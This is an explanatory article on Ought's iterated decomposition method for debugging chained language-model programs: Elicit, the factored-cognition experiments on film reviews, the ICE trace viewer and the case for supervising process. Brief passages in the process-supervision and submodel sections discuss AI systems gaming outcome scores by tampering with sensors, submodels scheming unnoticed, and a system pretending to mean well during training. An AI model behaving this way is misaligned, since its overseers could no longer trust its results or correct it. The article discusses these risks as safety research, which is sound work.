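# Iterated decomposition: Ought's method for refining language-model programs by hand

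## Answering questions about a paper with a chain of model calls

Iterated decomposition is a procedure for improving programs that answer a question by making many small calls to a language model. The developers run the program on questions whose answers they already know, search the record of each failed run for the step that went wrong, rebuild that step and run the program again. Ought, a small non-profit research lab, developed the procedure in 2022 while building software that helps scientists read research papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, January 2023) reports that the procedure raised the share of correct answers from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% for reporting how well participants had kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about papers on natural-language processing, the field that builds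 software to handle human language.

The three lower figures all come from one simple program, which Ought's product was running at the time. The higher figures come from programs that the developers had rebuilt and tested on questions they had set aside.

### Language models and the context window

A language model predicts text. Given the words "The dog chased the", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. In an example from Byun and Stuhlmüller, who managed the project at Ought, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave "cat" 12%, "man" 6% and "car" 5%. To produce longer text, the model repeats this process, with each chosen word added to the input for the next prediction. The model learns to predict text during training, when it repeatedly predicts the next few characters of passages from the web. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers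 that determine its output.

The input text is the prompt. A surprising number of tasks can be turned into text prediction with a well-worded prompt. Byun and Stuhlmüller wrote a prompt with two definitions, each followed by a colon and the word it defines, and then added a third definition, "A person or thing that precipitates an event or change". GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, continued with "Catalyst". Its predecessor GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, didn't follow the pattern and produced nonsense. A few-shot prompt contains worked examples like these, while a zero-shot prompt contains only instructions.

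Every model has a context window, a ceiling on the amount of text that it can process in one request. Developers measure it in tokens, the pieces into which the software cuts text, and by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* a token is about three-quarters of an English word. Ought did most of its work with an OpenAI model named text-davinci-002, whose window held 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. That had to cover the instructions, the question and the model's answer as well as any text from the paper. Most full research papers are longer, so a developer who wanted an answer from one had to decide which part of it to put into the prompt. (The model itself is gone. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 4 January 2024 as its shutdown date, so nobody can now rerun Ought's programs through OpenAI's service on the model for which the lab wrote them.)

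### A program with two steps

A language-model program gets around the limit. It is ordinary code that makes several model calls and passes the output of some to others. *Answering given paragraphs*, a chapter of Ought's tutorial on such programs, builds a short one that takes a paper and a question, such as "What was the study population?", and proceeds as follows.

1. For each paragraph of the paper, the program fills in a prompt that contains the paragraph and asks whether it answers the question, yes or no. The program records the probability that the model assigns to "Yes", sorts the paragraphs by that number and keeps the top three.
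2. It pastes the three paragraphs into a new prompt together with the original question. The model's continuation is the answer.

A paper of fifty paragraphs therefore takes fifty-one calls. The first fifty can run at the same time, since none depends on another. On Ought's sample paper, the program identified the study population as "children 1 to 59 months of age who weighed at least 38", and the output breaks off without a unit. The tutorial presents other defects in the design as exercises for the reader. Three paragraphs are sometimes too few to fill the prompt and sometimes too many to fit, and a program might rank paragraphs better if it showed the model two at a time and asked which better answers the question.

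Splitting the job also helps developers find errors. If the answer is false, a developer can check whether the three selected paragraphs include the right passage. If it is missing, the selection step failed; otherwise, the answering step did. With a single call that takes in as much of the paper as will fit, nobody knows which passage produced the answer, which Reppert and colleagues consider a serious weakness. Ought also had a longer-term reason for wanting steps that people can check, which was the safety of more capable systems. It built a viewer called ICE so that developers could inspect runs with hundreds or thousands of calls.

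### Elicit and select-then-generate

The questions came from Elicit, Ought's assistant for literature review. Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (2022) gives reasons for starting with literature review: researchers wanted help with it most, and Ought could borrow methods from the existing discipline of literature synthesis. At that time Elicit was the only project of a team of eight, funded by grants from Open Philanthropy and others concerned with the long-term effects of AI. According to Ought's *Elicit*, it later became an independent public benefit corporation, a company with a declared public purpose.

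Elicit was itself a chain of model calls. Ought's *Most important takeaways* (2022) describes how it worked on 25 April of that year. Elicit reduced the user's question to keywords, fetched titles and abstracts for up to 1,000 results from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, ranked them with one model and then another, and kept the top eight. Further models filled in a table with a row for each paper. One of them, which Ought had fine-tuned (trained further for this task) on roughly 2,000 examples, wrote what the abstract implied about the question. The table's information on a paper's findings came only from its abstract. Ought announced that Elicit would soon use full texts, and advised users to treat its output as "around 80-90% accurate".

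By the time of the experiments Elicit was answering questions about whole papers, about twenty standard ones and any that users typed in. It did so with an algorithm that Ought called select-then-generate, a close relative of the two-step program above. Its selection step used a separate, smaller model, monoT5. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, had made monoT5 by taking an existing language model, T5, and training it to continue a query and a passage with the word "true" if the passage is relevant to the query and "false" if it is not. To rank passages, the software takes the model's raw scores for the two words, a for "true" and b for "false", and turns them into a probability:

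P(relevant) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

It then sorts the passages by P. The ranker had to locate a placebo in a medical paper, but its training examples came from MS MARCO, a collection of questions that people had typed into the Bing search engine, with passages from the results. Ought used a version that its developers had trained more briefly on this collection. According to its model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that version usually performs better on other kinds of text.

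In the generation step, Elicit sent text-davinci-002 only the top-ranked paragraph, along with the paper's title and the question. The prompt asked for one phrase or sentence containing all the relevant information in the excerpt and nothing the excerpt did not support. It also warned that the excerpt might cite other papers. If the model could not answer, it was to return a fixed sentence saying that the excerpt does not mention the answer. Elicit's April 2022 prompt had asked for "not mentioned in the paper". The later wording is better because nobody can tell from an excerpt what the whole paper leaves out. But if the answer was in a paragraph that monoT5 ranked second or lower, the program still reported that there was no answer.

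This algorithm is the baseline in all three of Ought's case studies, where it scored 25%, 53% and 38%. Those scores are far below the 80 to 90% figure from April 2022, but the two are only loosely comparable. The earlier figure was informal guidance about a table drawn mostly from abstracts, whereas the case studies asked specific questions about full papers and graded the responses against prepared answers.

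### What a reviewer wants to know about a trial

Two of the three tasks concern randomized controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms, then treat each arm differently and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, the arms should be similar in everything except the treatment. One paper in Ought's collection reports a trial in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania in which researchers randomly assigned whole communities to receive either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo twice a year.

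Reppert and colleagues define a placebo as a substance or intervention that mimics the treatment without its "active ingredient". In the azithromycin trial, the placebo was the liquid in which the drug is normally suspended, in an identical bottle with an identical label. A placebo need not be a medicine; in a trial of pulsed electromagnetic field therapy, the comparison group used sham devices. Placebos are used for blinding, which keeps participants from knowing which arm they are in. People who know they are getting the real treatment may feel better, or report that they do, for that reason alone. Blinding can fail, so careful researchers check whether it worked. In one trial, they asked participants to guess their arm, and those on the drug were at least as likely to guess placebo as to guess the drug, which suggests that the blinding had worked. A trial is open-label if the researchers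 let everyone know who is getting what.

Adherence is the extent to which participants follow their assigned treatment. Ought's materials also count dropouts as part of adherence. In a small trial of a nutritional supplement, 10 of the 22 people in the placebo arm withdrew, against 4 of the 23 who took the supplement. The remaining groups of 12 and 19 were no longer purely random, because whatever made people leave also affected who was left. Some papers give counts, some only call adherence "generally good", and many do not mention it. Even counts can mislead. In one malaria study, the researchers thought their own adherence figures were implausibly high, and some caregivers turned out to have tablets left over.

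A reviewer collects these facts to judge a trial's risk of bias, the danger that its design or conduct distorted the result. Comparison with a placebo is usually stronger evidence than comparison with no treatment, especially if the blinding worked. Adherence affects how to interpret a disappointing result, because a small effect may come from a weak drug or from participants who did not take it. The reviewer then weighs the trials together, giving the better ones more influence. Software that gets the placebo or the dropouts wrong therefore misleads the reviewer about how far to trust each study.

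### How to score an answer

Ought graded its programs against a set of correct answers it called the gold standard. For the two medical tasks, two workers from the data-labelling platform Surge each wrote an answer independently, and then a trusted worker at Ought compared the two and wrote the final version, often with substantial changes. Accuracy is the share of a program's answers that match the gold standard. Ought judged free-text answers by meaning, so "true" counted as correct where the expert had written "yes". Some of the percentages are based on few cases. The placebo descriptions came from 20 trials, so the rise from 25% to 65% is a rise from 5 correct answers to 13.

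Accuracy is a poor measure of the selection step, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose that a paper has 40 paragraphs and that 4 of them contain information about adherence. A selection step picks 6 paragraphs, 3 of which are among the 4. Its precision, the share of the selected paragraphs that are relevant, is 3/6. Its recall, the share of the relevant paragraphs that it selected, is 3/4. The relevant paragraph that it left out is a false negative, and the 3 irrelevant ones that it let in are false positives. A single number, F1, combines precision and recall in such a way that a low value of either drags it down:

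F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that comes to 0.60. The table compares this step with one that picks a single relevant paragraph, as Elicit's step did when it chose well, and with one that picks nothing.

| Paragraphs selected | Relevant ones among them | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 92.5% |
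| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 by convention | 90% |

The useless step is as accurate as the useful one, because 36 of the 40 paragraphs are irrelevant and leaving out each of them counts as a correct decision. The step that selects one paragraph has the highest accuracy, though it misses three-quarters of the information.

Missing a relevant paragraph is also worse than including an irrelevant one. Reppert and colleagues found that the answering step tolerated irrelevant paragraphs fairly well, but it cannot use a paragraph it never receives. They therefore favoured recall over precision. One selection step, which looked for the trials that a paper describes, had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of only 0.14, for an F1 of 0.24. About six in seven of the paragraphs it passed on were irrelevant, but the program still gave more correct answers than the baseline.

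The terms "false negative" and "F1" also apply to finished answers. Here a false negative is an answer of "not mentioned" about something the paper does contain, which was the baseline's most common error on adherence. F1 measures how much the words in the program's answer overlap with those in the expert's, so "true" scores zero if the expert wrote "yes". Ought reported this F1 for the language-processing questions but based its decisions on accuracy.

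A developer who fixes a program by studying its failures will eventually fit it to the quirks of the papers studied. The usual safeguard is to split the cases into a development set, which developers use to find and fix failures, and a held-out test set, which they use only to measure the result.

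## 2018 to mid-2022: from splitting reasoning among people to supervising a model's steps

Ought wanted reasoning to be done in steps that people can check, long before any language model could carry out those steps. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded the organization to "leverage machine learning to help people think", according to Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $525,000 grant to get it started. In Ought's early work, people stood in for the models. Each participant did a small piece of a hard task without seeing the rest, and Ought tested whether the pieces added up to a good answer.

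### Factored cognition

Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, which is enough time to look up facts and do calculations but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. She could answer harder questions if she had 100 assistants, copies of herself who also have 15 minutes each but return their answers instantly. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, 10,100 people are helping her, and a third layer brings the number above a million. Factored cognition is any arrangement like this, in which sophisticated reasoning comes from many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought wanted to know which tasks, if any, could not be done with any number of layers.

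Ought's interest in the question came from machine learning's need for data. A model can learn Go from records of games, but there are no comparable records of people thinking through a problem with no clear answer. If people deliberate in small, explicit steps, and software records each step along with everything the person could see at the time, a model can learn to imitate the steps.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on Ought's board, had proposed building on this with iterated distillation and amplification. In amplification, an agent answers a question with help from copies of itself. In distillation, developers train a model to imitate the whole group's answers, so that one model can do the group's work faster. Copies of the new model then form the next group. If every agent consults two others, ten rounds of amplification without distillation produce a tree of about 2,000 agents,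 and twenty rounds produce about two million. With distillation after each round, the tree never has more than three.

In Ought's talk of May 2018, Stuhlmüller described how people would do the splitting. Each participant gets one question and a workspace, and can answer the question, make notes, or ask sub-questions, which go to other participants in their own workspaces. A budget limits the size of the tree of questions. Nobody works for more than about 15 minutes or sees another workspace, so nobody can build up understanding that isn't written down. Participants can also pass each other pointers to long texts. This lets them ask why the protagonist of a book crashed the car, for example, even though the book is too long to paste into the question.

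With pointers, such a system can in principle run any algorithm. Stuhlmüller reasoned that if it fails to solve a problem, it is because people working in short stints couldn't come up with the right algorithm. He expected particular difficulty with problems where people normally learn over time, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A participant with 15 minutes lacks the feel for the subject that a reader develops by solving the many easier problems before it.

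Stuhlmüller also made a safety argument in the talk. When developers train a system only on its results, they can't see what it is trying to do, because that depends on how it makes decisions. He wanted them to supervise the reasoning too, so that a bad outcome could only come about through steps that people had endorsed. In later notes on the talk, he admitted that it had conflated several ideas. A distilled model reproduces the group's answers but not its individual steps, so developers would still need some way to look inside it. He added that factored cognition was a research question, not a safety method in its own right.

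### Judging arguments about film reviews

In July 2018 Ought had two software prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork, but had tried out the idea only informally, with one user at a time, and thought it should have gone further (Ought 2018). By October 2019 more than 60 participants were putting in over 150 hours a week, and they were now evaluating answers in small steps instead of producing them. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* explains that developers know how to train a model when success is easy to measure or a person can easily judge the output, but that neither is true of a question like whether to have laser eye surgery. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a plan to hand the participants' work to models gradually.

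The main experiment appears in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which Ought (2020) published that January. An expert (an Ought employee) read a whole Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, and the expert argued for it either way. The shallow version of the argument supported the claim directly with quotations from the review, while the deep version supported it with subclaims, each backed by quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

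The judges had not read the review, and each judgement concerned a single step. Some judges saw the claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was in light of them. In the shallow version, a judge read at most 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal, from reviews that might run to 5,000 characters. (In debate, an earlier proposal for supervising AI systems, the judge usually reads the whole exchange.)

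Ought accepted a claim as true only if every step in its tree passed. At least four people judged each step, and the step passed if a chosen percentile of their estimates was above a chosen threshold. The analysis covered 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. In the table, precision and recall refer to accepted claims instead of selected paragraphs.

| What the judges worked from | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
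|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 0.91 | 0.42 | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim gave a median probability of 50% that it was true, for true and false claims alike. Rejecting every claim would have been right for 25 of the 49 (51%). The deep version was right for 34.

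Even this modest gain is doubtful, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each version after seeing the data. The bottom row uses the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest estimate for each step, and a threshold of 23%. The average claim drew about 32 judgements across four steps, so one very sceptical judge was usually enough to get it rejected. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Ought also said that its results did not show whether the shallow and deep versions differed. This comparison mattered most because the idea depends on larger trees doing better than smaller ones. Some judges in the deep version also had more text to go on.

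Ought examined the errors at an intermediate setting. Nine false claims had passed, and in eight of them judges had missed that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which out of context could describe teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. This was clear from details scattered through the review but not from any short quotation, and the rebuttal could contain only quotations. Twelve true claims had failed, some of them for a similar reason. A reviewer can make it obvious over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. Showing each judge a fragment conveys this kind of meaning poorly.

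Ought concluded that judging one step at a time can separate some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that participants disagreed so much that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. It expected larger trees and more varied evidence to help, but had not tried them. It also warned against generalizing, since its staff had written the claims and the trees and chosen claims that suited trees of this size.

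Owain Evans announced the results to AI safety researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). The computer engineer Wei Dai commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about, but nobody replied.

### From experiments to a product

In August 2022, when Ought took questions from the public online, it explained that choosing a task for the experiments had been about as hard as choosing the mechanism. It had to decide whether people should split up their reasoning about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, it was hard to know whether the mechanism didn't work or whether a simpler task would have given it a fairer test. In the film-review experiments, for example, judges' trouble with irony in a 200-character quotation could mean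 that factored cognition is flawed, or only that film criticism is a bad place to test it.

A product's users determine which tasks matter. Researchers who read clinical trials, for example, need to know whether a trial used a placebo, so a program that can't find out fails at a useful task. Ought also thought that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, would eventually have to move from theory to practice, and its staff liked building things. By then the models were just good enough for the change, and Ought described them as barely acceptable substitutes for crowd workers. Elicit used model calls in place of the people in the workspaces.

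Ought acknowledged that the best way to improve a product may be to use a bigger model, which wouldn't help anyone learn about decomposition. It also worried about splitting up tasks that didn't need it.

### The argument for supervising process

In April 2022 Ought published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which made a broader argument for building AI systems out of small steps. In it, Stuhlmüller and Byun place systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers adjust every part of a system to improve its final results. Their example is MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. One of its networks looks like a model of the world, but DeepMind trained all the networks together to win games, so this one need not represent anything a person would recognize. At the other end, developers trust a system because they understand its steps and how they fit together. For example, engineers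 expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

Question-answering software can fall anywhere along the spectrum. At one end, developers train a single network to turn questions into answers. At the other, they train separate models to write search queries, extract passages and summarize them, each on examples of people doing that step. OpenAI's WebGPT is in between, because it has separate steps but learns whichever search strategies lead to highly rated final answers. Iterated decomposition is also a mixture, since developers use final answers to find failures and the steps to work out what to repair.

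Stuhlmüller and Byun begin their case for process supervision with tasks whose outcomes can't be observed, or can't be observed in time. Software that tries to keep people watching videos gets feedback within minutes, but feedback on a forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades takes decades. AI trained only on outcomes would therefore get better at holding people's attention and persuading them than at policy or long-range planning. But if people can split a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, developers can collect examples and feedback for the short ones. The case depends almost entirely on whether long tasks can be split this way, which Ought's experiments with people had left open.

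The other benefit is that if developers never optimize the system as a whole for a final score, it has no such score to game. Developers can't write down everything that people want, so in practice they train a system to produce results that look good to an evaluator. A very capable system might find it easier to make results look good by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this benefit "safety by construction", but they say it requires people to understand the role of each component and have good arguments that it will fulfil that role. Somebody still has to judge the steps. The people who judged claims about film reviews approved steps that had no evidence behind them, even though nobody had trained a system to fool them.

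Stuhlmüller and Byun did not expect process supervision to prevail by default. If a developer has a program with clear steps and a score for its answers, training all the steps together on the score will nearly always raise it. But the steps then adapt to one another, and soon nobody can interpret any of them in isolation. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this an attractor, a state that systems tend to drift towards and rarely leave.

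Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest that process-based design might be an attractor too. In an advanced process-based system, one component might propose changing some weights because the change improves overall results. Another component would assess the proposal and reject it because the parts would no longer have clear roles. They concede that this attractor looks much narrower. It works only within individual systems, and it requires a fairly sharp line between components that have a clear role and those that don't. It also requires an owner who keeps insisting on clear roles when a competitor gets better scores without them, and they don't explain why an owner would.

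Stuhlmüller and Byun also acknowledged that researchers in computer vision and language processing had started with structured systems and replaced them with end-to-end training, in which a single signal adjusts the whole system. The structured systems were much worse on standard benchmarks, and nobody knew how to make them competitive. They were somewhat encouraged that most of the world's software used little machine learning, which in their view put process-based systems ahead in 2022. A reader commenting on Ought's plans for 2022 suggested also counting human brains, most of whose work nobody can inspect. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped only for partial success. They thought that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would want to supervise process where the stakes were highest, and could do so only if somebody had already learned how.

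### Whether people can split hard problems

Some readers replied that people should use their limited supervision to specify outcomes better. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that hard problems can be split up at all. Shortly before Ought's question session in August 2022, he published what he called an uncharitable rant against the whole approach. His main evidence came from companies, which split up tasks all the time and have serious trouble with coordination and misunderstandings as a result, even when everyone means well. For example, when a lawyer and a business owner draft a contract together, one knows contracts and the other knows what the business needs, but he would expect a better contract from one person who knows both. In the discussion of the post, he added that a tree of helpers favours messages that spread well. If an assistant far down the tree sends up a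 false but alarming claim, everyone who finds it convincing passes it on.

He also cited Ought's relay programming experiment, which Ought lists among its work on factored cognition. People worked on mathematical programming puzzles for a few minutes each and left notes for the next person. A participant had told Wentworth that people spent their turns catching up on the notes, until eventually somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

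Several researchers objected to the comparison with companies. Employees compete for credit and promotion, while copies of one model have no careers to protect. A company must also teach its procedures to every new employee, but a good procedure developed for a model can be used by every copy. Wentworth accepted the argument about procedures, and said that anyone who relied on it should make it central to their proposal and test it. He found the argument about incentives less convincing because he had seen start-ups of about 20 well-meaning people run into the same coordination problems. Before anyone played the relay, one of the researchers had predicted that ten-minute turns would be too short for a hard puzzle, because explaining unfinished work to a stranger takes so long. On that view, the relay failed mostly because its turns were too short.

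Stuhlmüller commented only that a deliberately one-sided post leaves other people to correct it, and he wasn't sure whether that was good or bad. In the question session, Ought said that part of its research goal was to understand where decomposition is useful, competitive or necessary, which leaves open the possibility that it is often none of these.

Wentworth's objection is serious for anyone who hopes to delegate arbitrary problems, including alignment research, because one subproblem that is hard to split can hold up everything that depends on it. It matters less for software that reads clinical trials. A relay player had minutes to understand a stranger's notes on a new puzzle, whereas Ought's developers could spend as long as they liked deciding how to split a question about placebos, and could then apply the same split to any number of papers.

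### Whether the parts can be trusted

A participant in the question session accepted splitting up the work but worried about the submodels, the models that each handle one step. Even if developers give feedback to each submodel, it might be misaligned, with aims that they can't see. Ought answered that small models are less likely to be scheming unnoticed, and that researchers can more easily work out how they work inside. Narrow tasks are also easier to specify, so developers can collect plenty of feedback on the kinds of input a submodel will receive and search for inputs that make it fail.

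The participant also wondered why such measures couldn't align a complete system if they can align a part. Ought based its answer on how developers train the whole system. It cited Ajeya Cotra's argument about how AI could take over, which assumes that developers optimize an entire system on one feedback signal. Such a signal can't distinguish a system that means well from one that pretends to during training. A system whose parts never train together on one signal doesn't fit that assumption. Ought did not rely on Elicit only giving advice, because it saw little difference between advising and acting for a highly capable system.

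Ought conceded that it could not avoid end-to-end training entirely, since every neural network depends on it to some extent. This limit applied to Ought's own programs, which used text-davinci-002, a general-purpose model that Ought could access only through OpenAI's service. Decomposition restricted what the model saw in each call and left a record of what it returned, but it did not make the model smaller or easier to inspect internally.

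Ought illustrated a submodel's work with the question of whether a study was double-blind, meaning that both the participants and the researchers were blinded. A program could check the two separately. For the participants, it would check whether there was a placebo and whether they knew which group they were in. To find out about the placebo, it would go through the paper one paragraph at a time, like the two-step program in Ought's tutorial. The submodel would then have a few sentences to read, and would typically return a confidence level and the phrases most relevant to the answer.

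## 2022: the Interactive Composition Explorer and the refinement loop

By late 2022 many researchers were building programs out of small model calls, but few were building tools for repairing them. Reppert and colleagues sampled 35 works, most from that year, and found that 25 proposed new ways to split up tasks and only six offered tools. They thought this shortage mattered for safety because, without better tools, they expected systems trained on outcomes to overtake such programs by a wide margin. Ought responded with a procedure for improving the programs and with the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), software that supports the procedure.

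### The five steps

The procedure is a loop.

1. The developer writes a minimal program that splits the task into subtasks a model can do. For the placebo question, a select-then-generate program like Elicit's would do.
2. The developer runs the program on a set of cases with gold-standard answers, such as papers from medicine, psychology and economics whose placebos people have already described.
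3. A person or a language model compares the program's answers with the gold standard and works out a score, such as accuracy or F1.
4. For the wrong answers, the developer looks through the execution trace for the step that failed.
5. The developer improves that step and returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the program performs well or when the developer runs out of time or money for model calls. Reppert and colleagues set no threshold for performing well. The score may not rise on every round, because a new prompt that corrects the program's output on one paper may introduce an error on another. The developer discovers such errors only by running all the cases again.

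While scoring, Ought occasionally noticed and corrected errors in its own gold standard. This is sensible, but it can inflate the program's score. Developers look hardest at cases where the program and the gold standard disagree, so they are more likely to find gold-standard errors that lower the score than errors that raise it.

The developer has the most options when refining the failing step. One is to split it further. For example, some papers report several trials, only some of which use a placebo, so a program might first list the trials and then ask about each one. The developer can also add retrieval, which fetches more or better text for the step to work from, or chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The simplest repairs are changes to the wording of the prompt or to the model's settings, such as the maximum reply length.

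A repair can also move part of the task from the model to ordinary code. In the tutorial *Factored Cognition Primer*, Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022) asked a model what $500 would grow to in 16 years at 3.7% interest, and it answered more than a million dollars. They then wrote a program that has the model write a Python expression for the calculation, evaluates the expression in Python, and puts the result in the model's prompt. With this program, the model gave the correct figure, $894.19.

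### How ICE records a run

ICE is mainly for step 4. It consists of a Python library that records what a program does, and a viewer that runs in a web browser. Ought released ICE and its tutorial on 28 September 2022 with the announcement *A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models*. By then Ought was already using ICE in its work on Elicit.

Calls to a language model are slow, so programmers usually put them in asynchronous functions, which can pause for a reply while other calls run. ICE records an asynchronous function if the developer adds a decorator, a short label on the line above the function that gives it extra behaviour. The developer can also have ICE record every asynchronous function in a file. ICE skips ordinary functions on the assumption that they are simple and fast. A mistake in an ordinary function therefore has no entry of its own in the trace,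 though the faulty result usually appears in the input to a later call.

For each call, ICE stores the inputs, the output, the source code and any intermediate values that the developer has chosen to record. The viewer presents them in three ways:

- The tree lists the calls in the order in which they ran, with each call under the function that made it.
- The table has a row for each call and a column for each recorded value, and the developer can sort and filter it.
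- The detail pane shows everything stored about one call.

Most prompts come from a template with slots, which the program fills with a question or a paragraph each time it runs. The detail pane colours the text that filled the slots, and pointing at a coloured passage shows the code that produced it. A developer reading a long prompt can then tell the fixed instructions from the text specific to one paper. Ought's *ICE UI guide* (2023) explains that this works only if the developer wraps the template in a small function named F; otherwise the prompt appears as plain text.

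Recording function calls with a decorator has since become common. For example, MLflow's *Manual Tracing* describes a decorator that logs a function's inputs, outputs and running time, and detects which function called which.

### Recipes, agents and modes

Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* (2022) defines the terms used in ICE. A recipe is a decomposition of a task into subtasks. An agent performs individual subtasks of fixed kinds, such as completing a text or choosing between "yes" and "no". It has no memory of earlier subtasks and no information about the recipe. The mode, set for the whole run, determines who or what acts as the agent.

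Ought's *Q&A without context*, a chapter of the tutorial, contains a recipe with a single model call. Slightly condensed, it looks like this:

```python
from ice.recipe import recipe

def make_prompt(question):
    return f'Answer the following question:\n\nQuestion: "{question}"\nAnswer: "'

async def answer(question):
    prompt = make_prompt(question)
    reply = await recipe.agent().complete(prompt=prompt, stop='"')
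    return reply

recipe.main(answer)
```

The first function puts the question into a template. The second sends the finished prompt to an agent and waits for the reply. The template leaves a quotation mark open after "Answer:", and the `stop` setting ends the reply when the model closes it. The last line starts the program at `answer` and makes ICE record the file's asynchronous functions. The trace has two entries:

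```
answer          input: the question       output: the reply
└─ complete     input: the full prompt    output: the reply
```

There is no entry for `make_prompt`, because it is an ordinary function, but the prompt that it built is in the input to `complete`.

The recipe's default question is what is happening on 9 September 2022. Ought was holding a hackathon that day on splitting up questions about clinical trials, but a model could not have learned this from its training. The tutorial's next recipe adds a short description of the hackathon to the prompt, and the model then answers correctly.

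The same recipe runs in several modes. In machine mode, the default, a language model acts as the agent. In human mode, a person types the answers at the command line. In augmented mode, a person can accept or replace the model's answer. ICE can also use different agents for different kinds of subtask.

Human mode comes from Ought's earlier experiments, in which people worked on small pieces of a task in separate workspaces. Ought defines a recipe's meaning independently of any model. If people did each step well, in isolation, the overall answer should be good. In principle, this lets a developer tell a bad decomposition from a weak model. If careful people following the recipe also get the wrong answer, a better model is unlikely to help. The test is imperfect if one person does every step, because people remember earlier steps and models do not. Reppert and colleagues' published accuracy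 tables include no runs by people, so they do not show how many of the remaining errors came from the decompositions rather than from text-davinci-002.

### One function, many calls

Two entries are easy to read, but traces grow quickly. The two-step program for papers produces a tree like this:

```
answer_for_paper
├─ get_relevant_paragraphs
│  ├─ classify_paragraph     (paragraph 1)
│  │  └─ classify
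│  ├─ classify_paragraph     (paragraph 2)
│  │  └─ classify
│  └─ ...                    (and so on for every paragraph)
└─ answer
   └─ complete
```

A fifty-paragraph paper yields about a hundred entries, and a development set of twenty such papers yields about two thousand, too many to read in order. ICE therefore has a menu that lists every function in the trace and how many times the program called it. If the developer selects `classify_paragraph`, the viewer highlights all its calls in the tree, lists them in the table and can hide unrelated entries.

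Seeing the calls side by side also helps the developer interpret each one. Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing ran the selection step on the azithromycin trial with a question about the study population. The model gave the first paragraph about a 2% chance of answering the question and another paragraph a 47% chance. The program keeps the three highest-scoring paragraphs whatever their scores, and most of the other scores in the printed results were below 25%. A developer who opened only the call that returned 47% could easily read it as a rejection and blame a step that had worked.

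Recipes that split questions repeatedly grow even faster. One recipe in the tutorial is a small version of the amplification that Christiano had proposed. It asks a model to break a question into two to five subquestions, answers each of them, and puts the answers into the prompt for the original question. Each subquestion can be split in the same way. If every question produces five subquestions, the number of model calls N for d layers of splitting is

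N(d) = 2 + 5 × N(d − 1), with N(0) = 1

The 2 stands for the call that writes the subquestions and the call that gives the final answer. One layer takes 7 calls, two layers take 37 and three take 187.

Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried this recipe on the question of how creatine, a dietary supplement, affects cognition. With no splitting, the model answered that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. With one layer of splitting, it described the evidence as mixed, and with two layers, as inconclusive. The answers became more cautious, but the tutorial does not compare them with a gold standard, so it does not show that splitting made them more accurate.

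### Tracing a wrong answer about a placebo

An invented example shows how a developer uses the trace. Suppose a 40-paragraph paper reports a trial of vitamin D for preventing colds. Paragraph 14 contains the gold-standard answer, that the control group took matching capsules filled with olive oil, but the two-step program answers "a sugar pill".

The developer opens the trace and sees that the selection step returned paragraphs 3, 22 and 37. Paragraph 14 is missing, so selection failed, and the answering step could not have got the answer right. The sugar pill came from paragraph 37, which describes an older trial by other researchers.

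To find out why the program didn't select paragraph 14, the developer selects `classify_paragraph` from the menu and sorts its 40 calls by probability. Paragraph 14 ranks sixth, at 18%. The model was classifying whether the paragraph answers the question "What was the placebo?", but the paragraph describes the placebo only as "matching capsules". The developer could change the question to "What did the control group receive?" or have the program keep six paragraphs rather than three. Before choosing, they should look at the other failed papers, since a fix for one paper's wording may not help with the others.

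Suppose instead that the selected paragraphs are 14, 22 and 37. Selection has worked, so the developer turns to the answering step. Its prompt contains both the olive oil and the sugar pill, and the model has described the wrong trial. Passing on more paragraphs would not help and might add distractions. The developer needs to change the answering prompt, perhaps by adding a warning about cited papers like the one in Elicit's prompt.

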